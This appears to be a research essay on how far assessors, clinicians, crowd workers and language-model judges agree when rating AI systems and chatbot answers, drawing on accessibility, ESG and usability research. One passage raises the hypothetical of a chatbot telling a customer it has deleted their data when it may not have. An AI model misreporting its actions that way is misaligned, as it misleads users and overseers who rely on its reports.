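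Two of these experts picked at random had only a 31% chance of giving the same answer, but a 78% chance of giving answers no more than one level apart. Most of the experts agreed that transparency was poor, but not on how poor. These figures come from a single question about credit scoring in general, and some of the experts may have had different systems in mind. They might have agreed more if they had all examined the same product.

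The experts found it even harder to agree on criteria. They split into three groups, and each group proposed five measurable characteristics of a transparent system. Cutting these 15 to five took up more of the workshop than anything else, partly because the experts disagreed about who was responsible for making credit scoring transparent. The organisers had already simplified the task by asking everyone to treat "ethical" as meaning "transparent" during the workshop.

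Pokholkova and colleagues write that repeating this kind of workshop with well-chosen experts would be very unlikely to produce new characteristics. But three groups in the same room at their workshop had trouble agreeing, which gives some reason to doubt that claim and supports the suspicion that CertifAIEd assessors could draw up different criteria.

Finally, the organisers asked the experts to score the current state of credit scoring on each of the five characteristics. The experts declined because they doubted their scores would be accurate, and pointed out that they had no real system to examine. This seems sensible. Assessors in a certification scheme do examine a real system, but they are less free to decline because the client is paying for a verdict.

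### Agreement and interpretation

The table orders these tasks roughly by how much interpretation they require, starting with the least.

| Task | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company disclosed a specified fact? (Wan and colleagues) | Two researchers per item | 89.4%; kappa roughly 0.75 |
| How fully does a document report an evaluation? (Reuel and colleagues) | Two volunteers per item | 85.4%; alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
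| Does an employer comply with a hiring law? (New York State Comptroller) | City officials and state auditors | One case against at least 17 potential cases at the same 32 companies |
| How good are a company's safety practices? (Future of Life Institute) | Up to seven experts per area | Not published |
| How transparent is AI credit scoring? (Pokholkova and colleagues) | 11 experts | 31% chance that two experts gave the same answer |
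| Does a product meet ethical criteria tailored to it? (CertifAIEd) | One assessor, then a certifier | No published figure |

In published figures, agreement is generally lower on tasks that need more interpretation. This suggests that interpretation reduces agreement but doesn't establish it, because the tasks also differ in their assessors, scales and evidence. A better test would be to have the same assessors judge the same product, answering some questions that need little interpretation, such as whether the company has a written complaints procedure, and some that need more, such as whether it treats complaints with indifference.

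CertifAIEd assessments, such as Vienna's, mix technical and ethical criteria. A single agreement figure for the whole scheme could look acceptable because assessors agreed on the technical criteria, even if they hardly agreed on the ethical ones. If IEEE runs a study, it should report agreement separately for each criterion.

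## How far do raters agree about what an AI model says or does?

Researchers have much more data on the narrower judgement of whether a single answer or conversation from an AI model is harmful, fair, honest or in line with a rule. These studies are cheap to run because several raters can read the same hundred texts without needing a client or a 150-page file. Agreement between raters ranges from about 0.8 down to zero, and is occasionally negative.

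### Clinicians rating mental-health answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented users, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

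The three psychiatrists agreed very little. Depending on the factor, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist was between 0.09 and 0.30, and averaging all three scores never raised it above 0.56. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clear the answer is about the limits of AI, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20.

In interviews afterwards, two psychiatrists described different standards for scoring boundaries, which explained much of the gap. One gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the more lenient one scored 4. Both standards are defensible, and reading the answers more carefully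 would not have brought the scores together.

The coefficients may make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were on the other factors. Each psychiatrist's overall average was between 3.6 and 4.2, so the answers may not have differed much in quality, which would lower the ICC. On answers to users with suicidal thoughts, which were among the most disputed, a typical score was about 0.6 points from the middle of the three. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as a sign of more harm. If the first description is right, the psychiatrist it presents as the most worried about harm was the least worried.

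*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians trained and practised together, then rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, choosing from best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm and not relevant. Alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases.

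The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, based on criteria such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. Bentley and colleagues had also settled in advance the question that divided the psychiatrists. Under their scoring guide, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI cannot get the top rating for boundaries. This probably helped the clinicians agree, but the study differed in other ways too. The conversations covered a deliberately wide range of risk, the researchers gave feedback after every 30 conversations, and all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study.

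In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose best practice and another chose high potential for harm. This happened in about 5% of all pairs of ratings. The scoring rule may partly explain it. The worst item decides the rating for a whole dimension, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Clinical expertise alone does not ensure agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated single chatbot replies for concerning behaviour, and their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.31.

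### Crowd workers and the public

Developers trained early chat models partly by asking raters to choose the better of two answers, then adjusting the models to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Most of the major papers on this method do not report how often the raters agreed, according to a review that Jafari and colleagues cite.

In *SHARD* (2026), three crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, compared each of 50 pairs of answers and chose the more helpful answer or a tie. Kappa was 0.48. *SHARD* also reports that at least two of the three workers agreed on 49 of the 50 pairs, but three people choosing at random between three options would produce a majority 78% of the time.

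Some disagreement is related to raters' backgrounds. Raters often disagreed in DICES, an older dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors predicted the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to AI models for harm, from 0 to 100. Raters who had encountered more toxicity online tended to give higher scores, and more educated raters lower ones. But raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, while features of the requests explained about 27%. The make-up of a panel can therefore shift its average score, but a rater's background doesn't reliably predict how that person will score a particular request.

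People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range. One asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A nurse might ask that for a good reason, but a person in danger might ask it too. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), researchers chose borderline requests that an automated safety filter had misjudged, and kappa between human annotators was 0.55. The same annotators would probably have agreed more on an ordinary mix of requests, so a published kappa partly reflects how hard the chosen cases were.

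Agreement depends as much on the question raters are asked as on the case they are judging. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person tried to support another. Median weighted kappa was 0.76 on whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's experiences and feelings, usually by asking questions, which raters can see in the text. It was 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings, which raters have to infer.

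Crowd workers found such inferences even harder. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered the reply dismissive. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the other person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

### When written instructions work

Two raters given the same written instructions may still disagree. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied how often Lita, an AI companion that kept notes about how it was changing, wrote a new note that repeated an old one. Two members of the research team separately read 100 pairs of notes and judged whether the second note was worth storing, given the first.

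The two coders agreed barely more than chance on which pairs of notes were redundant (kappa 0.02). One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24. They had nine pairs in common, and about 8.6 would be expected if each had picked that many at random. Agreement was little better on a stricter question, whether both notes recorded the same specific realisation (kappa 0.08).

The wording is harder to apply than it looks. Lita's notes about a washing machine and about the thickness of soba broth describe different events, but both could show that Lita pays attention to small things. Whether the second note adds anything depends on what the notes are for, and the coders had to decide that for themselves. Ikeda and Ishikawa did not test whether different instructions would have helped.

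Written criteria worked much better in an earlier study of AI legal research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) classified each tool's answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Three labellers did the first round. A fourth, who had only the written criteria and had not discussed the task with them, then labelled a sample of 48 answers. The fourth labeller agreed with the original labels on 41 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. Because the sample was small, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, but even 0.6 would be far above the result for Lita's notes.

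The legal task was easier partly because the labellers could look up whether an answer was true. One tool, for example, generated the claim that a Nebraska case had reversed a US Supreme Court decision. Someone with legal training can read the Nebraska case, find no mention of the decision, and know that a state court has no power to reverse the Supreme Court on federal law.

Magesh and colleagues had also divided the verdict into smaller questions: whether the answer was factually right, whether it cited sources, and whether those sources supported it. They had decided in advance how to treat awkward cases. An answer that was right but covered only part of the question counted as correct, and a single false statement made an answer a hallucination. So the labellers never had to decide how much error was acceptable, which is often the hardest part of applying an ethical criterion.

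Very small tests can show high agreement even when the scoring is unreliable. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (Flynn, 2026) reports perfect rank-order agreement between two people who scored an AI model's moral reasoning, but they compared scores on only four questions, and one of them had designed the scale. Flynn acknowledges that this result does not establish reliability.

### Language models as raters

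Many researchers now use another language model to do the rating, because it can score thousands of answers quickly and cheaply. These raters are often called model judges, and researchers check them by comparing their ratings with people's ratings of the same sample of answers.

Model judges can agree well with human raters. Bentley and colleagues gave four model judges the same 30-item form as the clinicians, and each judge's alpha against the clinicians' majority rating was between 0.77 and 0.82, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and people agreed on whether a text was unsafe with a kappa of 0.71 for models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. Despite their high overall agreement with the clinicians, Bentley and colleagues' judges each missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians' majority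 considered potentially very harmful.

Model judges sometimes agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework*, the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the model judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians. This can happen because each clinician's score combines a view that clinicians share with some individual error. A comparison between two clinicians is affected by both clinicians' errors, while a comparison between a clinician and a very consistent judge is affected mainly by the one clinician's.

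If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are unrelated, one clinician's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at the square root of 0.41, or about 0.64. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.49 by 0.64 gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the same average, so the judge would predict the group's average better than a typical clinician would. This calculation doesn't show whether the group's average is right.

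Model judges agree less with people on harder material. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, kappa between a model judge and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. The drop was much steeper in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), where three models voted on whether answers had handled conflicting evidence properly. Their kappa with human reviewers was 0.64 when the evidence contained conflicting opinions, but only 0.15 when it contained misinformation. The reviewers' kappa with one another was at least 0.5 for every type of conflict, so ambiguity alone does not explain the models' low agreement with them on misinformation.

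Lopsided samples can lower kappa for model judges, as they do for human assessors, even when raw agreement is high. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 78% to 87% of chatbot counsellors' replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because both the judge and the annotators rated most replies harmful. The paper still describes the alignment as strong.

Two AI models used as judges can also disagree badly with each other. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) put 5,760 travel questions to four models, varying the user's stated age, gender, race and location to see whether the advice changed. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 4 on eight aspects.

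| Aspect of the answer | Alpha between the two judges |
|---|---|
| Caution | 0.42 |
| Acknowledging risk | 0.41 |
| Practical usefulness of the advice | 0.32 |
| Reference to specific places | 0.21 |
| Hedging | 0.20 |
| Equity language | 0.13 |
| Mention of cost | −0.11 |
| Technical detail | −0.35 |

Equity language is the closest of these to an ethical criterion, and an alpha of 0.13 is far too low to say how well a particular answer did on it. The result for cost is more surprising, because anyone can check whether an answer mentions money. But the judges had to decide how much discussion of cost earned a 2 and how much a 3. A yes-or-no question about whether the answer discussed cost might have worked better.

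Alpha can fall below zero when one judge is consistently harsher than the other. Rafe and Das say that their judges used different thresholds, but that on the aspects with positive alphas both picked out the same combinations of model and user as scoring high or low. They therefore sensibly rely on comparisons between groups of answers, which a certification scheme with a pass mark could not do.

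Model judges often differ in harshness. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), Google's Gemini models scored answers about a point higher on a five-point scale than the other judges did. In *SpecEval* (2025), which checked models against their developers' published rules of behaviour, a Gemini model was the most lenient judge and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the strictest. A judge's harshness can also depend on the subject. One of the three safety filters in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two did, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. Agreement between pairs of filters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

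The closest of these tasks to an ethics assessment is in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules. The requests forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as a request for a confident sales pitch with no caveats. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges often interpreted the same principle differently.

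This disagreement had a large effect on the findings. Among the requests that most divided the OpenAI models, a majority vote of the judges found a problem with all five models' answers for 9.7% of requests. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. A scheme with several assessors would also have to choose between requiring a majority and accepting a single objection, and that choice could greatly change its failure rate even if its criteria stayed the same.

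Model judges may agree because they share the same biases, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Ikeda and Ishikawa cite research showing that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. If two judges both favour length, they will both overrate a long, poor answer. One check is whether judges agree with each other more than with people. Bentley and colleagues' four judges did not. Their alpha with one another was 0.78, in the same range as their alphas with the clinicians.

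Agreement between repeated runs of one judge is even weaker evidence. GPT-4o's alpha across five runs in the same study was 0.98, which shows only that its ratings barely changed between runs. Ikeda and Ishikawa used GPT-4o to look for redundant notes, and it found them in 5.8% of 398 pairs when the instructions were in Japanese but in 0.3% of the same pairs when they were in English.

### From single answers to whole systems

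An assessor who judges a whole system can look at many answers, so some errors will cancel out, but differences in standards between assessors will not. Suppose a scheme had required each model to average at least 3 in a psychiatrist's scores for boundaries. The lenient psychiatrist, who never scored an answer below 3, would have passed all four models, and the strict one would have failed them all. Reading more answers would not have resolved this disagreement, but agreeing beforehand on whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI might have.

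Assessors probably also agree more often about AI systems when the questions are specific. For example, they would probably agree more often on whether a customer who receives wrong advice from a company's chatbot can reach a named member of staff than on whether the company is accountable for the chatbot's mistakes. The first question, however, covers only part of what accountability means.

Agreement coefficients can change from one model to another. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, for example, were much more spread out for GPT-5's answers than for any other model's. An ethics scheme that measured agreement on an email classifier therefore could not assume the same coefficient for a companion chatbot.

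Raters in these studies also did not have to reach an overall verdict. An assessor of a whole system has to decide how many bad conversations are too many. Two assessors could agree that three conversations out of 90 were harmful and still disagree about whether the product should pass.

Some of what an assessor needs to know is not in the text. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) had nine people judge from text alone whether AI models had followed an instructed procedure. The models had followed it in 15 sessions, and the raters recognised none of them. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a customer that it has deleted their data, the transcript looks the same whether or not it has. Raters could all agree that the reply was reassuring, but an assessor would have to check the system's records to find out whether the data had been deleted.

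## Why do assessors disagree?

Suppose the privacy lawyer and the machine-learning engineer separately assess a hiring tool that scores written job applications. Recruiters see each applicant's score with a breakdown, and rejected applicants get an email giving the main reason. The lawyer fails the tool on the criterion "users can understand the decision", and the engineer passes it.

Apart from any pressure from a paying client, the two assessors may have disagreed because they looked at different parts of the system or gathered different evidence. They may have read the criterion differently, disagreed about how serious a flaw was, or weighed the tool's strengths and weaknesses differently. The lawyer may just have been stricter than usual that day. Or the two may disagree about what an employer owes the people it turns down. Whoever runs the scheme needs to know which explanation is right,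 because rewriting the criterion would do little good if the engineer never saw the rejection emails.

### Accessibility audits

Web accessibility audits are the closest well-studied parallel, because auditors also judge a digital product against written criteria. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which set out how to make web pages usable by people with disabilities. W3C meant the criteria in version 2.0 to be testable, which for tests a machine cannot do means that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators should agree on the result.

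In *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012), Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper asked 25 experienced evaluators to audit four web pages separately. Agreement averaged between 70% and 75% and almost never reached 80%. Their earlier study, *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), found that 22 experts missed the 80% agreement target on about half the criteria.

The 2012 study measured agreement as the share of evaluators who gave the most common verdict, which is a generous measure. Trained novices scored 72%, about the same as the experienced evaluators. But *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016) reports that two novices picked at random agreed on only 54% of the criteria.

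Ethics assessors would probably agree less often than this, because many WCAG criteria concern things anyone can inspect, such as whether a page has a descriptive title, and W3C wrote them with testing in mind. However, the WCAG evaluators had no client to organise the evidence for them, and that help might have led them to agree more often.

The 2016 study is especially useful because its evaluators explained their verdicts, which shows several causes of disagreement. The evaluators were 20 undergraduates who had attended about 14 hours of lectures on accessibility. Each judged one page against 38 criteria, choosing pass, fail or not applicable.

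### Scope and evidence

Some students disagreed about what they were supposed to assess. One criterion covers moving and blinking content, and they were unsure whether it applied to banner advertisements. Another requires menus to be consistent from page to page. Some students marked it as not applicable because they had only one page to assess, while others explored nearby pages and found menu options in a different order.

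The lawyer and the engineer could easily make the same kind of mistake. If the employer wrote the rejection email, the engineer might assess only the software the developer sells, while the lawyer might also assess the email because it is all most applicants see.

Scope also accounts for much of the disagreement between agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. MIT Sloan reports that the average correlation between five agencies' ratings was 0.61. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies and divided their disagreement into three parts.

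| Source of disagreement | What differs between agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How they measure the same matter | 56% |
| Scope | Which matters they include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each matter counts towards the rating | 6% |

Assessors in a single scheme should disagree less about scope than rating agencies do, because each agency designs its own method. But scope could still cause a lot of disagreement in CertifAIEd, where assessors help to set it.

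Assessors with the same scope may still gather different evidence. The students used different browsers, which enlarged text and highlighted the selected part of a page differently. Some also overlooked a small form for entering an email address. With the hiring tool, the lawyer and the engineer might accurately report different findings. The lawyer might interview ten rejected applicants and find that most cannot say why they were rejected, while the engineer might read the design documents, submit a few test applications and get clear explanations.

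Research on usability testing gives some idea of how much shared evidence helps. Usability evaluators look for features that confuse people, often by watching them try a product. Different evaluators tend to report different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 measurements of the overlap between two evaluators' lists, which is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each evaluator reports ten problems and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. These figures are not comparable with the accessibility ones, because they don't count agreement that something is fine.

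In ten of the measurements, the evaluators all watched the same users, and the median overlap was about 51%. (Sauro counts nine and gives a median of 59%.) In the other 23, the median was 17%. The studies differed in other ways too, but seeing the same evidence seems to increase agreement a great deal while still leaving a lot of disagreement.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because assessors notice different things. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found between them, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. So the lawyer and the engineer might notice different things even if they were given the same 150-page file.

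### Reading the criterion

"Users can understand the decision" has at least two ambiguous words. The users could be the recruiters or the applicants. Understanding could mean being able to repeat the reason, or knowing enough to spot a mistake. An applicant who reads "other candidates had more relevant experience" can repeat the reason but cannot tell whether the tool missed two years of their work.

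Assessors can read a criterion differently and still reach the same verdict. One WCAG criterion discourages images of text. Some of the students failed a page because its styling code was embedded in its main code, which has little to do with images. Others failed it because it had images containing text, such as film icons. These verdicts would count as matches in an agreement statistic, but the two groups would have told the page's owner to fix different things.

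Clearer wording would solve only some of these problems. In *Evaluating Conformance to WCAG 2.0*, Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues asked 17 beginners on a one-week course to judge the same page. The beginners reached roughly 80% agreement on only nine of 25 basic criteria. Alonso and colleagues identified three sources of unreliability: comprehension, knowledge and effort. All three could affect judgments of the hiring tool. The engineer may know that software can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the score, and the lawyer may not. One may read 20 rejection emails and the other 200. Training might improve comprehension and knowledge, but probably not effort.

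Fischer, who tests websites for a living, reports that professional testers often disagree even when they share the same checkpoints and detailed rating instructions. One reason, he says, is that it can be hard to decide which criterion a problem belongs under. For example, if a rejection email gives no contact address, the lawyer might count that against accountability and the engineer might count it against understanding.

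### Severity and weighting

Suppose an engineer and a lawyer assessing a hiring tool both find that one in 50 of its rejection emails gives the wrong reason. The engineer might consider this a good error rate, while the lawyer might fail the tool because the employer has told some applicants something false about themselves.

Usability professionals often disagree this sharply about severity. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 of them analysed recorded test sessions, nine in one group and ten in the other. Of the problems that more than one person reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one professional and minor by another. Two assessors would disagree this sharply less often, because a group of nine or ten is more likely to include someone at each extreme.

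When a product does well in some respects and badly in others, assessors who weight those respects differently can reach different verdicts. Suppose both assessors give the recruiters' screen 8 out of 10 and the applicants' email 4, and the pass mark is 6. If the engineer gives the screen 70% of the weight and the lawyer gives it 30%, the engineer passes the tool with 6.8 and the lawyer fails it with 5.2.

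Weights explained only 6% of the disagreement between ESG agencies, but that figure may not apply to ethics assessments. ESG ratings combine many indicators, so changing the weight of one often makes little difference, whereas a single ethical criterion may depend on two or three considerations. Assessors also need to know whether a product must satisfy all of them. Alonso and colleagues point out that W3C had not explained how to combine partial results within a criterion, and that it was sometimes unclear whether to join them with "and" or "or". If recruiters understand the hiring tool's decisions but applicants do not, the tool passes under "or" and fails under "and".

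Measurement, the largest part of the ESG disagreement, combines differences in evidence, reading and severity. It also includes what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, where an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in specific categories. Similarly, an engineer who admires the hiring tool's design might score it generously on explanations, privacy and accountability. The engineer's disagreements with other assessors would then go in the same direction on each criterion and would not cancel out in the total.

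### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, classifies disagreement by its pattern across many cases. The book defines "noise" as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. Suppose the lawyer and the engineer each score three hiring tools out of 100 on how well users can understand the decision.

| Hiring tool | Lawyer | Engineer | Difference |
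|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 10 |

Level noise is variation in assessors' average strictness. Here the lawyer is ten points stricter. Pattern noise is variation in how assessors respond to particular cases, after allowing for their average strictness. For example, the lawyer ranks tool B highest and the engineer ranks it lowest. Perhaps the tool gives applicants full explanations but shows recruiters only a number, and the lawyer takes "users" to mean applicants while the engineer takes it to mean recruiters. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. If the lawyer scored tool A again next month and gave it 61, the six-point change would be occasion noise.

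If the three kinds are independent, their squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The largest kind of noise therefore matters most. If level noise is ten points, pattern noise eight and occasion noise five, total noise is the square root of 189, or about 13.7 points. Eliminating occasion noise would only reduce the total to 12.8, while eliminating level noise would reduce it to 9.4.

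Some causes of disagreement can produce more than one of these kinds of noise. An assessor who treats every flaw as serious mostly adds level noise. Differences in scope, reading and weighting usually add pattern noise, because they raise some products' ratings and lower others'. But they add level noise if nearly every product has the same flaw, as when one psychiatrist marked down almost every chatbot answer for not mentioning that it came from an AI. Differences in evidence can add pattern noise if one assessor always interviews applicants, or occasion noise if the result depends on which applicants happened to answer the phone.

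Correcting for the wrong kind of disagreement could make things worse. The lawyer and the engineer both gave tool B 60. Adding ten points to all the lawyer's scores would correct the average difference between them, but it would also raise the lawyer's score for tool B to 70 and create a disagreement about that tool.

Occasion noise is hard to measure because people remember their earlier judgements. The nearest evidence here comes from three usability laboratories, in Turkey, the Netherlands and Britain, that each tested the same oven control panel, reported the problems they found, and analysed their own test data again a few weeks later. Vermeeren, Attema and colleagues, in *Usability problem reports for comparative studies*, found that each laboratory's two reports overlapped by only 72%, 43% and 37%. Ordinary day-to-day variation is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because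 the laboratories switched to a shared, more structured method for the second analysis. The shared method did not make the laboratories agree more with one another.

Vermeeren and colleagues also tried to find out why a problem appeared in only one of a laboratory's two reports. For 57 of the 102 moments of difficulty they examined, the reports had too little detail to tell. An ethics scheme would have the same trouble unless its assessors recorded the evidence and reasoning behind each finding.

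### Are disagreements about values errors?

The lawyer and the engineer can still disagree after settling all their other differences, even if neither has overlooked anything. Suppose they agree that "users" means applicants, and they read the same 200 rejection emails. Each email gives one plain reason that almost anyone could follow, but leaves out most of what determined the score. A complete explanation would confuse many applicants. The engineer thinks the simple version serves applicants better, but the lawyer thinks people cannot challenge a decision unless they know everything that counted against them.

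One response is to treat this disagreement as an error and tighten the criterion until assessors agree. The scheme could require every email to name, in plain language, the three factors that lowered the applicant's score most. The best argument for doing so is fairness. Two developers with identical tools should get the same verdict, and they should know the requirements before they build. A tighter criterion still reflects somebody's values, but the scheme has to state them publicly, where people can object, instead of leaving each assessor to apply their own.

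Precise criteria can also work well. WCAG's colour contrast criterion gives exact values to check against, and it was among the criteria that students in the 2016 study judged most accurately when working alone.

Others treat disagreement about values as information that a scheme should report. Tightening criteria can leave out important things that are hard to specify. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, discusses Gian Sampson-Wild's argument, made in List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*, that W3C's insistence on testable criteria excluded techniques that would help some people with cognitive disabilities. WebAIM also calls the 80% target "totally arbitrary".

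ESG researchers make a similar case. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against defaults, but Berg (2025) notes that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome and advises investors to choose a method that fits their priorities. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. A developer could likewise name three factors in every email and still leave applicants confused. An employer that cares about appeals would learn more from a report that two of five assessors thought applicants could not challenge a decision than from a simple pass.

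The philosopher James Brusseau took part in an ethics evaluation with a team of philosophers, engineers and doctors, who examined an AI device that looks for signs of heart disease in electrocardiograms. The developer had trained it on data from a limited area, so it might work less well for some racial groups. In *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020), he explains that people with a strict view of solidarity could ask patients from well-represented groups to wait until the developer had verified that the device worked for everyone else. People with a more flexible view could allow its use straight away, provided the developer began collecting the missing data. More evidence about the device would not show which view was right.

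Some of the team's difficulties arose simply because it changed its list of ethical principles several times and had to rebuild the discussion each time. One concern was that a cheap test may lead patients to demand more tests, which leaves less public money for other things. The team first discussed this under beneficence (doing good) and later under justice. It eventually settled on the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

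Even then, it seemed the discussion might never end. To force a consensus, each member filled in a short form that described every issue and matched it to a principle. The team then compared the forms and quickly agreed on a final list, though Brusseau admits that this lost some ethical nuance. The forms mainly helped the team agree on how to describe and classify the issues, which is easier than deciding whether a device is acceptable. They also recorded where the members differed, so a scheme could report disagreement by collecting the same forms and publishing a summary.

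Recording individual views before discussion is important because discussion can hide disagreement. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists* (2002), 11 specialists inspected a website separately and then met in groups. Their lists of problems overlapped by only 9% on average, yet they felt they largely agreed. The students in the 2016 accessibility study also worked in pairs after judging alone. Judged against the experienced evaluators' majority verdict, in 71 cases one member of the pair had been right about whether the page violated a criterion and the other wrong. The pairs settled on the right answer in 35 of these cases and the wrong one in 36, which is no better than chance.

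Organisers of a scheme who report disagreement risk presenting careless work as a difference in values. The students' use of different browsers, for example, was not a difference in values. Organisers should therefore agree on the scope, share the evidence and clarify the wording before they attribute any remaining disagreement to values. They could also ask assessors to read each other's written reasons and say whether they would change their verdicts.

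Tightening a criterion works best when it concerns facts, procedures or minimum protections, such as whether every rejected applicant receives a true reason and a way to question it. A clear line is usually better than one that varies by assessor, even if reasonable people might draw it in slightly different places. Reporting disagreement works best for trade-offs between two good things, such as a simple explanation and a complete one. Brusseau distinguishes practical tensions, which can be resolved with more data, money or work, from theoretical ones, which can't be resolved at all. A developer might resolve a practical tension by offering a short explanation with a link to a longer one, and the scheme could then require that.

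A scheme that issues certificates still has to pass or fail each system. It could require the minimum protections for a pass and publish the assessors' differing views on everything else. If a trade-off can affect the verdict, the scheme should decide in advance how to settle it and publish the rule. Otherwise, whether the hiring tool passes could depend on whether the lawyer or the engineer assesses it.

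## Does training make assessors agree, and does longer training help more?

Training can greatly increase agreement between assessors, but it often changes little, and the number of hours is a poor predictor of its effect. Most of the evidence comes from two medical jobs that resemble ethics assessment. Research reviewers read reports of medical trials and judge whether flaws in the method could have distorted the results. Clinical examiners watch trainees with real or simulated patients and score their performance.

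### One hour of training or eight

The most direct test of longer training had only four participants, all doctoral students of physical therapy who had never judged trials for bias before. Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training*, randomly assigned them to minimal or intensive training. The students used a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, to mark each possible source of bias in a trial as low, high or unclear risk.

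All four students attended a one-hour lecture on what each kind of bias is and why it matters. Two of them then received only optional reading. The other two received written instructions for judging trials of physical therapy for knee pain, discussed them with an experienced rater, and practised on ten articles. The rater went over their answers with them after the fifth and tenth articles. Their training took about eight hours in all.

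Each student then judged 56 trials alone, and each pair discussed its disagreements and agreed on joint answers. The table gives weighted kappas, first between the two students in each pair and then between each pair's joint answers and those of two experienced raters. Blinding means keeping people unaware of which treatment a patient received.

| Possible source of bias | Within pair, 1 hour | Within pair, 8 hours | With experts, 1 hour | With experts, 8 hours | Gain against experts (95% interval) |
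|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the trial randomised patients | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.49) |
| Blinding of patients | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| Blinding of therapists | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.11 (−0.34 to 0.55) |
| Blinding of people who measured the results | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 (−0.12 to 0.44) |
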